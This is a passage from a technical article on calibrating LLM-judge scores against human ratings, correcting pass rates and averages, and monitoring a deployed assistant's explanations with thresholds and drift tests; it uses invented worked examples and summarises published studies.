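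The features are more useful for showing how a judge differs from people. All six judges gave long answers lower scores than people did, other things being equal, which is the opposite of the bias many studies report. However, these estimates can point to the wrong cause. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to mark down answers with headers, Bridge estimated a penalty of 1.0 for headers but 3.1 for lists.

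Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) model individual raters in *LLM-Rubric*. Their judge answers nine questions about a conversation with a technical-support assistant, one on the user's overall satisfaction and eight on qualities such as conciseness and citations. A small neural network uses the judge's probabilities for all nine answers to predict how a particular person would rate satisfaction from 1 to 4. Some of its weights are shared by all raters and others are specific to one person, so the network can learn that someone rarely gives a 4 or cares a lot about citations.

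The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of artificial conversations and tested it on 223 real ones, which the users had rated. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with users' satisfaction, compared with 0.14 for the judge's direct answer. Calibrating only the satisfaction question gave 0.21, and using all nine questions without the personal weights gave 0.20, so the method needed both the additional questions and the personal weights.

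Hashemi and colleagues also report that the root mean squared error fell from 0.90 to 0.42, which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.35. Always guessing the average rating had an error of 0.82. On the artificial conversations, the error from guessing the average should be close to the ratings' standard deviation, so the network's error of 0.40 would require a correlation of at least 0.88, but the reported correlation is 0.40. The error and the correlation therefore cannot describe the same pooled set of ratings, and the correlation is safer to rely on. The judge was also an old model, GPT-3.5.

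Developers can try a simpler version of this idea by fitting a separate isotonic curve for each rater. In one test, the network also received each person's answers to the other eight questions. Removing the personal weights lowered the correlation from 0.72 to 0.58, and adding personal isotonic curves then raised it to 0.65.

A judge may also be too generous to one kind of output and too harsh to another, so its errors cancel in the full sample. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) addresses this with multicalibration, which requires the average residual to be close to zero within each group and at each level of the judge's confidence. Its method, CaLLM, handles choices between two answers, so one group could be comparisons in which the first answer is much longer. Developers can name the groups but don't have to, because the method also searches a numerical representation of the texts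 for places where the judge errs consistently.

The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets of human preferences. The median reduction in calibration error was 64% for groups defined by answer order, 60% for those defined by length, and 46% for those defined by which company's model wrote the answer. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most, fell by 24%. Naming the groups reduced the errors further.

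CaLLM learns from many more human labels than most of the methods it beat, which accounts for some of its lead. But it also beat ordinary calibration methods that used labels. It was weakest on small datasets. The remaining error for answer order was 2.8% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 13.4% on one of 709.

| Method | What it models | Human labels for fitting | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
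| Bridge | Text features that shift the judge | 20 to 320 | Better accuracy and calibration than the raw judge, mostly without the features |
| LLM-Rubric | Nine criteria and each rater's habits | 741 | Correlation with satisfaction up from 0.14 to 0.35 |
| CaLLM | Groups in which the judge errs consistently | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Accuracy up 4.6 points, log loss down 24% |

With 300 rated explanations, the developers in the invented example could reasonably fit a line and perhaps a separate adjustment for each common type of action. They have too few ratings to search for unknown groups.

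Another option is to pool several weak judges. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) first use many automated ratings to estimate a few underlying skills that each prompt requires and each model has to some degree. They then use human labels, as few as 10% of the full set, to learn how much people care about each skill. This lets them predict human ratings for individual prompts, with confidence intervals, even when no single judge is reliable.

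### Correcting a pass rate

The correction for an average is easiest to follow for a score with only two values, pass and fail.

In another invented case, people pass 150 of 300 explanations and fail the other 150. A judge model passes 135 of the 150 that people passed, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It fails 105 of the 150 they failed, so its specificity is 0.70. The judge then passes 60% of 10,000 new explanations.

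Let $\theta$ be the share that people would pass and $p$ the share that the judge passes. The judge's passes include good explanations that it recognised and bad ones that it missed:

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = 0.50$$

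People would therefore pass about 50% of the explanations, while the judge passes 60%. Of every 1,000 explanations, the judge passes 450 of the 500 good ones and 150 of the 500 bad ones, or 600 in total.

The size and direction of the bias depend on the true rate, so subtracting a constant 10 points would not correct it. This judge overestimates any rate below 75% and underestimates any rate above it. It also understates differences, so a real improvement of 10 points raises the observed rate by only 6.

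Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add confidence intervals that allow for two sources of error: the limited number of outputs that the judge assessed and the limited number of human labels behind the sensitivity and specificity. With $n$ assessed outputs, $m_1$ labelled passes and $m_0$ labelled fails, the variance is approximately

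$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{spec}\,(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{sens}\,(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}}{(\text{sens} + \text{spec} - 1)^2}$$

In the invented case, this gives a 95% interval of about 7.5 points on either side of 50%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels, so having the judge assess another million explanations would barely narrow the interval. A developer who ignored the judge's errors would report 60%, give or take 1 point, which is far from the true rate. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate the sensitivity and the specificity. In simulations with the same judge, their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected intervals almost never did.

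They also recommend starting with a pilot of about ten labels of each type, then collecting more of whichever type adds more uncertainty. In the invented case, the best split would be about 180 fails and 120 passes, but this would narrow the interval only from 7.5 to 7.3 points. To get that split, the developers would also have to find failing and passing explanations before anyone had rated them.

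The 300 human labels alone would have given an interval of ±5.7 points, narrower than the corrected one. The correction divides by a number less than 1, here 0.60, so it magnifies every error in its inputs. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the corrected estimate to be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On the easier AlpacaEval benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

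### Adding the average residual

There is a more efficient way to use the same labels, and it also works for scores from 0 to 100. The developers calibrate all $N$ scores and average them. They then take a random sample of $n$ explanations with human ratings, average the residuals, and add the result:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat H_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(H_j - \hat H_j\right)$$

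This is a form of prediction-powered inference. Suppose the developers in the invented example fitted their line last month and now use it to calibrate 10,000 new scores. The calibrated scores average 52. The developers collect ratings for a random 300 of the new explanations and find that the ratings are on average 2 points below the calibrated scores, so they estimate an average rating of 50 for all 10,000. If they had fitted the line to these 300 ratings, the residuals would average exactly zero and the line would already include the correction.

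A poor calibration line makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the sample is random and the line comes from other data. If the predictions are all 15 points too high, the average residual will be about −15, and adding it to the average prediction corrects the error.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation. With an unlimited supply of scored explanations, the first average has no sampling error, so only the residuals matter. The score accounts for a share $r^2$ of the variance $\sigma^2$ of the ratings and leaves the residuals the rest:

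$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2(1 - r^2)}{n} \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \text{ for human ratings alone}$$

At a correlation of 0.60, the variance is 0.64 times as large. Each human label then gives as much precision as 1/0.64, or about 1.56, labels would without the correction, so the 300 rated explanations are equivalent to 469. The 95% interval for the average rating narrows from ±2.3 points to ±1.8.

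| Correlation with ratings | Worth of each label | Labels that match 1,000 human-only labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.10 | 910 |
| 0.60 | 1.56 | 640 |
| 0.80 | 2.78 | 360 |
| 0.90 | 5.26 | 190 |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* sets a minimum squared correlation of 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). Below that, it advises developers either to use the human ratings alone or to improve the judge and test it again on new data. The invented judge model passes with a squared correlation of 0.36, but the two small judges in Tiwari's study would fail.

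Calibration matters even though the estimate is unbiased without it. If the hypothetical developers used raw scores in the formula, each label would be worth only 1.25 labels used without the judge. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of 30 instead of 20, each label would be worth only 0.69, and the developers would do better to ignore the judge.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on people's choices between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. It treated a random 10% of the choices, fewer than 50 for each pair of models, as the human-labelled sample. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with calibrated or tuned predictions, 35 to 44 with raw predictions, and 76 to 96 with the sensitivity and specificity correction. In several cases the uncorrected judge's interval never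 contained the true win rate.

For pass-or-fail scores, tuning a single weight on the judge's verdicts works as well as full calibration. For scores with more values, a flexible curve gave narrower intervals than a line in simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues when the true relation was curved. The choice between a line and a curve affects only the precision, because all the corrected methods were about equally reliable.

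In the invented pass-or-fail case, a calibrated estimate from the same 300 labels would have an interval of about 4.5 points on either side, narrower than with the human labels alone (5.7) or the sensitivity and specificity correction (7.5).

The older correction has one advantage, which is that it stays accurate when the pass rate changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. Suppose that under these conditions people passed 50% of the labelled sample but would pass 80% of the new explanations. The judge will pass 78% of the new explanations, and the formula recovers 80%. Adding the old average residual of −10 points gives 68%, and calibrating each verdict with the old data gives 61%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the labelled sample and the new data had different pass rates.

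This advantage is narrow, because whatever raised the pass rate may also change the judge's errors. If the new explanations are longer and the judge's specificity falls to 0.50, the formula gives 87%. A new random sample of human ratings avoids this problem with either method.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Developers most want cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may be better at the task than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that in this situation a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision. The limit applies when the judge agrees with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, because the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones is then at most 0.5.

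An invented set of 1,000 answers shows why. The model gets 900 right, and the judge gives the correct verdict on 900 of the 1,000. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, the squared correlation is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. If it misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, each label is worth only 1.25. If it passes every answer, its verdicts carry no information, even though 90% of them are correct. As the model's success rate approaches 100%, the value of a label in the best case approaches two.

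The proof covers every unbiased method that uses only the verdicts, provided that the true verdict and the judge's verdict are both pass or fail and the human labels come from a simple random sample. For judges that give a graded score, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit only for the prediction-powered estimator. The limit loosens as the judge improves. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could reduce the number of human labels needed for the same precision to as little as a quarter.

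In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, the gain was below two, and often much smaller, except when strong models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, but the limit depends on the gap between judge and model, so it also applies when newer judges assess newer models.

Without correction, such a judge can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and 80 of them are right. Models A and B both answer those 80 questions correctly, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15 right. Under this key, these extra right answers count as wrong, and the models' remaining mistakes count as right. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

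Real models do not overlap so neatly, but the effect is still visible. When Dorner and colleagues marked ten leading models on MMLU against Llama-3-70B's answers, 79% of which were correct, the ranking changed considerably.

Judging is often easier than doing, so a judge model may recognise a missing purpose more reliably than the assistant avoids leaving one out. Larger savings are then possible, but only if the judge's agreement rate with people exceeds the assistant's pass rate. If people would pass 95% of the invented assistant's explanations, a judge that agrees with them 93% of the time is still subject to the limit.

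### How many human ratings to buy

Developers often check a judge against some human ratings and then set the ratings aside. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping them in the final estimate and planning their number in advance. The judge scores every output in the first stage, and people rate a random part of them in the second. The plan has four steps:

1. Work out $n^*$, the number of human ratings that would give the required precision without a judge.
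2. Estimate $r^2$ from a pilot study.
3. Choose the number of outputs to score, $N$, and calculate how many of them people need to rate.
4. Draw those outputs at random, collect the ratings and apply the correction.

Kim's variance formula gives the number for the third step:

$$n = \frac{n^*(1 - r^2)}{1 - r^2\, n^*/N}$$

To estimate the average rating to within 2 points, the hypothetical developers would need about 384 rated explanations without the judge model. If the squared correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings is 0.36, they need about 285 when the model scores 1,000 explanations and about 250 when it scores 10,000. Scoring more explanations can't reduce the number below $n^*(1 - r^2)$, or 246.

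The main risk is that the pilot overstates how well the judge agrees with human ratings. The 95% interval for the invented correlation runs from 0.52 to 0.67, and the minimum number of explanations is 280 at the low end and 212 at the high end. Kim advises planning with a low correlation, which here means buying about 280. The method treats human ratings as the standard, so it does not correct any faults in them.

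People can rate a smaller share of the outputs on which the judge predicts human ratings well, but this saves few ratings. In Kim's example, the judge predicts ratings well for 500 outputs ($r^2$ of 0.8) and poorly for another 500 (0.3). To match the precision of 200 human-only ratings, people need to rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in all, compared with about 101 if they rate equal shares. The largest saving in the cases Kim tried was 12.9%, and the saving was barely 2% when the squared correlations were 0.6 and 0.3.

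Unequal shares require weights. If explanation $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of selection for human rating, its residual counts $1/\pi_i$ times:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat H_i + \frac{\delta_i}{\pi_i}\left(H_i - \hat H_i\right)\right]$$

where $\delta_i$ is 1 if people rated the explanation and 0 if they did not. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the probabilities are correct. The developers set the probabilities themselves, so they know that those are correct.

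The invented sample needs these weights if the developers drew equal numbers from each fifth of the score range. Suppose they rated 60 of the 500 explanations in the lowest fifth and 60 of the 5,000 in the highest. Each residual from the lowest fifth then has a weight of about 8, and each from the highest has a weight of about 83. Without weights, the rare low-scoring explanations would have far too much influence on the average.

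When scoring also costs money, developers can divide a fixed budget between the two stages. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026) derives the best division for a related estimator. The ratio of rated to scored outputs should be

$$\frac{n}{N} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{residual}}}{\sigma_{\text{prediction}}}\sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of a score}}{\text{cost of a human rating}}}$$

In the invented example, the standard deviation is 16 for the residuals and 12 for the calibrated scores. If three human ratings of an explanation cost \$3 and a score costs one cent, a budget of \$1,000 is best spent on three ratings each for about 320 explanations, which take up 96% of the cost, and scores for about 4,150 others.

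That money may be better spent on rating more explanations once each than on rating each explanation three times. The developers needed several ratings of the same explanation to measure reliability, but raters' personal errors also average out over many explanations. Spreading 900 ratings over 900 explanations instead of 300 lowers the standard error of the corrected average from 0.92 points to 0.74, provided the raters' errors are independent.

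To compare two versions of the assistant, the developers need human ratings for both, because the judge model may favour one of them. With 300 rated explanations of each version, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±2.6 points, compared with ±3.2 for human ratings alone. If both versions performed the same tasks, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises choosing a set of those tasks and having people rate both versions' explanations for each one.

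## Monitoring a system with the score

Suppose the assistant in the invented example is deployed and writes 10,000 explanations a week. The developers could track the weekly average score, or use the score to flag individual explanations for a person to read. Errors that affect every explanation can distort both the average and the flags. Flags are also less reliable because individual scores contain random errors and bad explanations are rare.

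### Flagging rare failures

In the invented example, 2% of the explanations are inadequate, meaning that users cannot tell from them what the action was for. The score flags 70% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Of 10,000 explanations, it therefore flags 140 of the 200 inadequate ones and 980 of the 9,800 adequate ones. Only 140 of the 1,120 flags are right, or one in eight. If $b$ is the share of inadequate explanations, $s$ the share of these that the score catches and $f$ the share of adequate ones that it wrongly flags, then

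$$\Pr(\text{inadequate} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.70}{0.02 \times 0.70 + 0.98 \times 0.10} = 0.125$$

The same score looks much better where failures are common:

| Share inadequate | Flags per 10,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,030 | 3% |
| 2% | 1,120 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 44% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 88% |

Benchmarks for judge models often resemble the last row. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe the judges that Netflix uses to check short messages telling viewers why it recommends a title. About 54% of the roughly 900 messages in their benchmark were failures, a far higher share than among the messages the system generates. They kept the two classes nearly equal to have enough bad examples to learn from, and they warn that results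 on the benchmark are not defect rates in live use.

Flags that are wrong seven times out of eight can still save a lot of work. People who read the 1,120 flagged explanations find 140 of the 200 inadequate ones, whereas 1,120 random explanations would contain about 22. But the developers should not block an explanation or blame a new version of the assistant because of a single flag. For half the flags to be right, the score would have to wrongly flag only 1.4% of adequate explanations.

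A catch rate of 70% is also slightly optimistic for this score. If scores and ratings have a bell-shaped joint distribution with a correlation of 0.60, flagging the lowest-scoring 11% of explanations catches about 60% of those rated in the lowest 2%.

The share of inadequate explanations that the score catches is hard to measure because they are rare. A random sample of 300 explanations would contain about six. If the score caught four of the six, the 95% interval would run from 22% to 96%. Sampling more low-scoring explanations turns up more inadequate ones, but those the score misses are among the high-scoring explanations, so people have to read some of those too.

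### Choosing a threshold by cost

A looser threshold catches more failures but requires more reviewing time. The next table gives invented figures for three thresholds, again with 200 inadequate explanations in 10,000. The last column shows the number of additional reviews per additional failure caught, compared with the row above.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Total flags | Share of flags that are right | Reviews per additional catch |
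|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 276 | 29% | 3.5 |
| Medium | 140 | 1,120 | 12.5% | 14 |
| Loose | 180 | 3,120 | 6% | 50 |

If a review costs \$1, the medium threshold is the best of the three when a missed failure costs between \$14 and \$50. Above \$50, the loose threshold is better, even though 94% of its flags are wrong.

Developers who can estimate the probability $p$ that an explanation is inadequate can also use it to decide whether to let the explanation through, send it to a person for review or block it automatically. Suppose a missed failure costs \$20, a review costs \$1 and always gives the right answer, and blocking an adequate explanation costs \$5. The expected cost is then $20p$ dollars for letting the explanation through, \$1 for a review and $5(1-p)$ dollars for blocking it. Letting it through is cheapest when $p$ is below 5%, blocking is cheapest above 80%, and review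 is cheapest in between. An average flag from the medium threshold has a probability of 12.5%, so it should go to review.

### Sending doubtful items to people

A score near the threshold is one sign of doubt. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, look for others in the behaviour of a panel of judge models that choose between two answers by majority vote. Their method needs no human labels and uses three warning signs:

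- $U$ is high when the panel as a whole is close to undecided.
- $C$ is high when individual judges are unsure, or when their answers differ from what the other judges' answers would predict.
- $S$ is high when the judges' probabilities change after someone swaps the order of the answers or alters the grading instructions.

The method converts each sign to a percentile $z$ among reference items, written as a number from 0 to 1, and combines them:

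$$\text{risk} = 1 - \left[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\right]^{1/3}$$

An item with percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 has a risk of 0.71, compared with a plain average of 0.63, so a single strong warning has more influence than it would in an average.

The researchers compared the panel's verdicts with known answers or human preferences. The table covers the three largest of their five benchmarks. The figures for the higher-risk half can be calculated from the other two columns.

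| Benchmark | Error, all items | Error, lower-risk half | Error, higher-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 34% | 20% | 49% |
| HaluEval (made-up facts) | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 23% | 6% | 40% |

On the higher-risk half of the Chatbot Arena items, the panel did about as well as chance. Handing those items to people would therefore lose almost nothing, although some of the panel's apparent errors are probably differences of taste among users.

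Simpler measures of uncertainty worked almost as well as the new method. In the lower-risk half of HaluEval, the error was 8.1% with the best of the four simpler measures tested and 7.9% with the new method. On Chatbot Arena, it was 22.2% and 19.5%, respectively. A team with only one judge could start with the spread of the judge's probabilities or how much its judgments vary across repeated runs.

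Some panels are confident only because the judges share a bias. Ba and colleagues report that their method finds more of these cases than other methods do, but it cannot detect a mistake that every judge makes with every wording, because the panel's behaviour would look normal. If 6% of the verdicts in the lower-risk half are wrong, 5,000 accepted verdicts contain about 300 errors. Developers should therefore also have people check a random sample of the accepted items.

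### Why an average moves when quality does not

The weekly average can change because the users change. Suppose that, in the invented example, calibrated scores are 10 points too high for explanations of moved files and 10 points too low for explanations of deleted emails. With equal numbers of each, the errors cancel. If explanations of moved files later make up 80% of the total, the average is 6 points too high, even though the assistant explains both kinds of action as well as it did before.

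A new version of the assistant can have the same effect even if the users stay the same. In the invented editing test, padding raised the calibrated score by 5.4 points but the human rating by only 1, so a version that padded every explanation this way would appear to improve by 4.4 points more than it did. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) distinguishes this problem from a change in users. The requests may be identical, but the old calibration no longer applies because the new system answers them in a style that the judge scores inaccurately.

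The judge may change too, if the company that runs the model updates it or someone on the team edits the prompt. The developers can detect this by storing a few hundred old explanations and having the judge score them again every week. The explanations stay the same, so any change in their scores beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the judge. Raters can also become stricter or more lenient, so the developers should include a few stored explanations in each batch that people rate.

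| Scores of stored explanations | Human ratings of stored explanations | Mean residual on new explanations | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Stay the same | Moves | The judge changed |
| Stay the same | Change | Moves | The raters changed |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | Moves | The judge misreads the new explanations |
| Stay the same | Stay the same | Stays near zero | Any change in the average is probably real |

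A real change in the average may still have a cause other than a change in the assistant. If users start asking for more complicated actions, explanations may get worse on average even though the assistant explains each type of action as well as before. Separate averages for each type would show this.

### Testing the mean residual

The most direct check is to collect human ratings for a random sample of current output and see whether the calibrated score still predicts them on average. Reviews of flagged explanations can't replace this sample, because flagged explanations are not typical.

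For a sample of $n$ explanations, let $\bar e$ be the mean residual and $s_e$ the standard deviation of the residuals. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar e}{s_e/\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose the developers in the invented example rate 100 new explanations. On the raters' 7-point scale, the mean residual is −0.4 and the standard deviation is 1.0. The standard error is 0.1, so $t$ is −4, and the 95% interval for the mean residual runs from −0.60 to −0.20. If the true mean were zero, a sample mean this far from zero would occur about once in 8,000 samples. On average, people now rate the explanations 0.4 points lower than the score predicts, which is about 7 points on the 0-to-100 scale. The developers should lower the reported average by 0.4 until they have fitted a new calibration function.

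The calibration may no longer work even if the test result is not statistically significant. With 100 labels and the same standard deviation, the test detects a true shift of 0.28 points only 80% of the time. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points that often would take about 780 labels. The developers should decide in advance how large an error they can accept, for example 0.3 points, and continue unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the mean residual lies between −0.3 and +0.3. With 100 labels, the mean residual must be within about 0.1 of zero to meet this condition.

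Weekly tests also cause false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a year of tests on a sound score would produce two or three. The developers can avoid most of these by reacting to a single week only when its mean residual is more than three standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about once in seven years. To catch slower changes, they can pool the residuals from several weeks. The mean over eight weeks has a standard error of 0.035, small enough to reveal a lasting shift of 0.1 that weekly tests would usually miss.

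Errors can cancel and leave a mean residual of zero. If the calibrated score is half a point too low for poor explanations and half a point too high for good ones, the weekly average is right but a threshold is in the wrong place. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals in each tenth of the score range when an average is not enough. For flagging, the residuals near the threshold matter most.

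### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan built a full evaluation procedure around this test. It compares several policies, meaning versions of a system that differ in model, prompt or settings:

1. Collect reference labels for a small share of one policy's answers and use them to calibrate the judge's scores.
2. Generate new answers from every other policy, then score and calibrate them.
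3. Label a small sample of each policy's answers and test whether the mean residual is zero.
4. If a policy passes, use the calibration for it. If it fails, recalibrate with labels from that policy or give no average for it.
5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling the data 2,000 times and fitting the calibration again each time. Use the residuals to correct each estimate.

They tested the procedure on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies: a base system, a near copy of it, a premium model, a system with a different prompt, and a deliberately unhelpful system. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels.

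The 95% intervals calculated from the raw scores never contained the true average in 50 repetitions. Intervals from the full procedure contained it about 95% of the time. Those from an alternative that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration but did not correct its bias contained it only 70% to 89% of the time.

With labels for 5% of the prompts, the procedure also put 99% of policy pairs in the right order. Across all the sample sizes and label shares tested, it averaged 94%. Adding answer length to the calibration improved the ranking.

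Landesberg and Narayan report that the 99% result cost 14 times less than labelling everything, given that a reference label costs 16 times as much as a judge's score. This saving matches a calculation in which only one policy gets labels. If the residual test also required labels for 5% of the answers from each of the other four policies, the saving would be about ninefold. Smaller test samples would cost less but could miss moderate shifts.

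Instead of generating new answers, teams sometimes reweight old logs, giving more weight to answers that the new system would have been likely to write. This failed here, with one standard version ordering only 38% of pairs correctly and a version with stabilised weights ordering 47% correctly, which is close to guessing. The old system had rarely written the kind of answer that the new ones typically give, and reweighting can't supply answers missing from the logs. A developer assessing a new version of an assistant should therefore generate new answers with it.

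The base calibration passed the residual test for the near copy, the premium model and the system with a different prompt. It failed for the unhelpful system, with a mean residual of −0.31. The calibrated scores for that system were much higher than the reference labels, so using them without the test would have badly inflated its average.

This demonstrates the statistics convincingly, but it is an easy case for the test. A deliberately unhelpful system differs more from the base system than most updates do, and detecting a small shift would require many more labels. The experiment's reference labels also came from a language model, GPT-5. If GPT-5 and the judge both overrated long answers by the same amount, the residuals would stay near zero as answers grew longer, and the test would pass while people became less satisfied. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the procedure recovers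 human judgements, or how many labels it needs when raters disagree. Landesberg and Narayan expect teams to use human ratings or business outcomes as the reference in practice. The same steps would work with those labels, but the reported accuracy and savings might not hold.

### Upkeep in a large service

Netflix ran such checks during a five-week trial with tens of millions of members. Its judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week on three requirements. When an explanation failed, the model that wrote it received the judge's reason and could try again up to three times. The system dropped explanations that still failed, because the company considered a bad explanation worse than none. Over 75% eventually passed.

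Retries let more bad drafts through this kind of gate than you would expect from its accuracy on single drafts. Suppose a judge catches 70% of bad drafts, its errors are independent, and the writing model produces only bad drafts for a certain film. The chance that at least one of four drafts passes is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%. So it makes sense that Netflix's weekly human check takes separate samples of explanations that passed at once, those that passed after revision, and those the system dropped.

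The check covers about 300 explanations a week, with more from newer titles, where Kong and colleagues expect problems to appear first. At least three people rate each one, and the majority decides. The company then calculates how often the judge and each rater catch the failures, how often they pass the good explanations, and how often their reasons for rejecting an explanation match. An alert follows if, on any of these measures,

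$$\text{judge} < \text{mean of raters} - 2 \times \text{standard deviation of raters}$$

The standard is looser in weeks when people also find the sample hard, so the judge is not blamed for difficult material. But it is just as loose when the raters are careless. If three raters catch 90%, 89% and 88% of failures, the judge has to catch 87%. If they catch 95%, 90% and 82%, the average is still 89%, but the judge can fall to 76% without an alert. With only three raters, the estimated standard deviation is very uncertain, so it would be safer to set a fixed minimum as well.

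When an alert occurs, the team revises the judge's instructions using the enlarged set of human labels. A person reviews the new instructions before they go live, and the old ones remain available in case the change goes wrong. No alert occurred during the five-week trial, so the company has tested this response only offline. The trial was also too short to show much about slow changes over years.

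The people reading the samples also found problems that the agreement measures did not reveal. Some explanations met all three requirements but were confusing. Others compared two stand-up specials that shared surface features but came from very different cultural settings. When such a problem recurs, the company's writing experts revise the guidelines that both raters and judges follow. Developers should therefore read some of the rated outputs themselves as well as track the statistics.

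When the share of first drafts that pass falls and stays lower, Kong and colleagues treat this as a sign that the writing model has become worse. A stricter judge would also lower the share, so their conclusion depends on human ratings to show that the judge is stable.

### Replacing the judge model

Developers eventually replace the judge, often with a newer model that does better on general tests. The old threshold may not suit the new judge's scores, even if both judges rank explanations in the same order. In the invented example, raw scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 20. If they follow a bell curve, a threshold of 36 flags about 1,150 of 10,000 explanations. Suppose a new judge ranks the explanations identically, but its scores average 70, with a standard deviation of 15. The same threshold then flags only about 120, and the developers would need to raise it to 52 to flag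 the same explanations as before.

The ranking may also get worse. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. Ten researchers scored model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and the best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are newer than Fable 5 and were among the leading models on general tests of agents, but they were near chance on this benchmark.

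These results don't prove newer models are worse judges. With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and the true range is somewhat wider because many pairs share a proposal. The test conditions may also have been unfavourable. A reader commenting online on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Even so, the results give no good reason to expect a newer or generally more capable model to judge better on this task.

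Skill at a related task is not enough either. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), the best model, Opus 5.5, beat the best human experts at designing experiments for a given problem, reaching the same results with less than half the computing. But a model designing experiments can learn from the results as it works, while a model choosing between two proposals has to predict which one experts will value.

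Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 48% of the time at low reasoning effort and 60% at the highest. Reversing the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. For the 18 pairs of proposals written in answer to the same question, removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points, because the models had given too much weight to how well a proposal answered it. A new effort setting or prompt therefore needs the same validation as a new judge.

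The developers in the invented example can reuse their 300 rated explanations for part of this work if they did not use them to write the new prompt. They should run both judges on the same explanations, compare the judges' correlations with the ratings, fit a new calibration function and set a new threshold. They also need ratings of recent output, because the old sample may no longer represent what the assistant writes. For a continuous chart of the weekly average, they should have the new judge score a sample from earlier weeks instead of joining the two judges' scores into one line.

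### A schedule of checks

For the invented assistant, with 10,000 explanations a week, a reasonable schedule would be:

| When | Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Have the judge rescore 200 stored explanations | A change in the judge |
| Every week | Have people rate 100 random new explanations, then test the mean residual | A calibration that no longer fits |
| Every month | Pool the residuals by type of action and score range | Errors that cancel in the average |
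| Every month | Have people read 300 random unflagged explanations | Failures that the score misses |
| Every three months | Repeat the editing test and have people rerate stored explanations | New shortcuts, or a change in the raters |
| Before a new judge, prompt or setting goes live | Run the old and new judges side by side on rated explanations | Lower agreement, or a threshold that no longer fits |
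| When a new version of the assistant goes live | Rate a random sample of its explanations | A style that the judge misreads |

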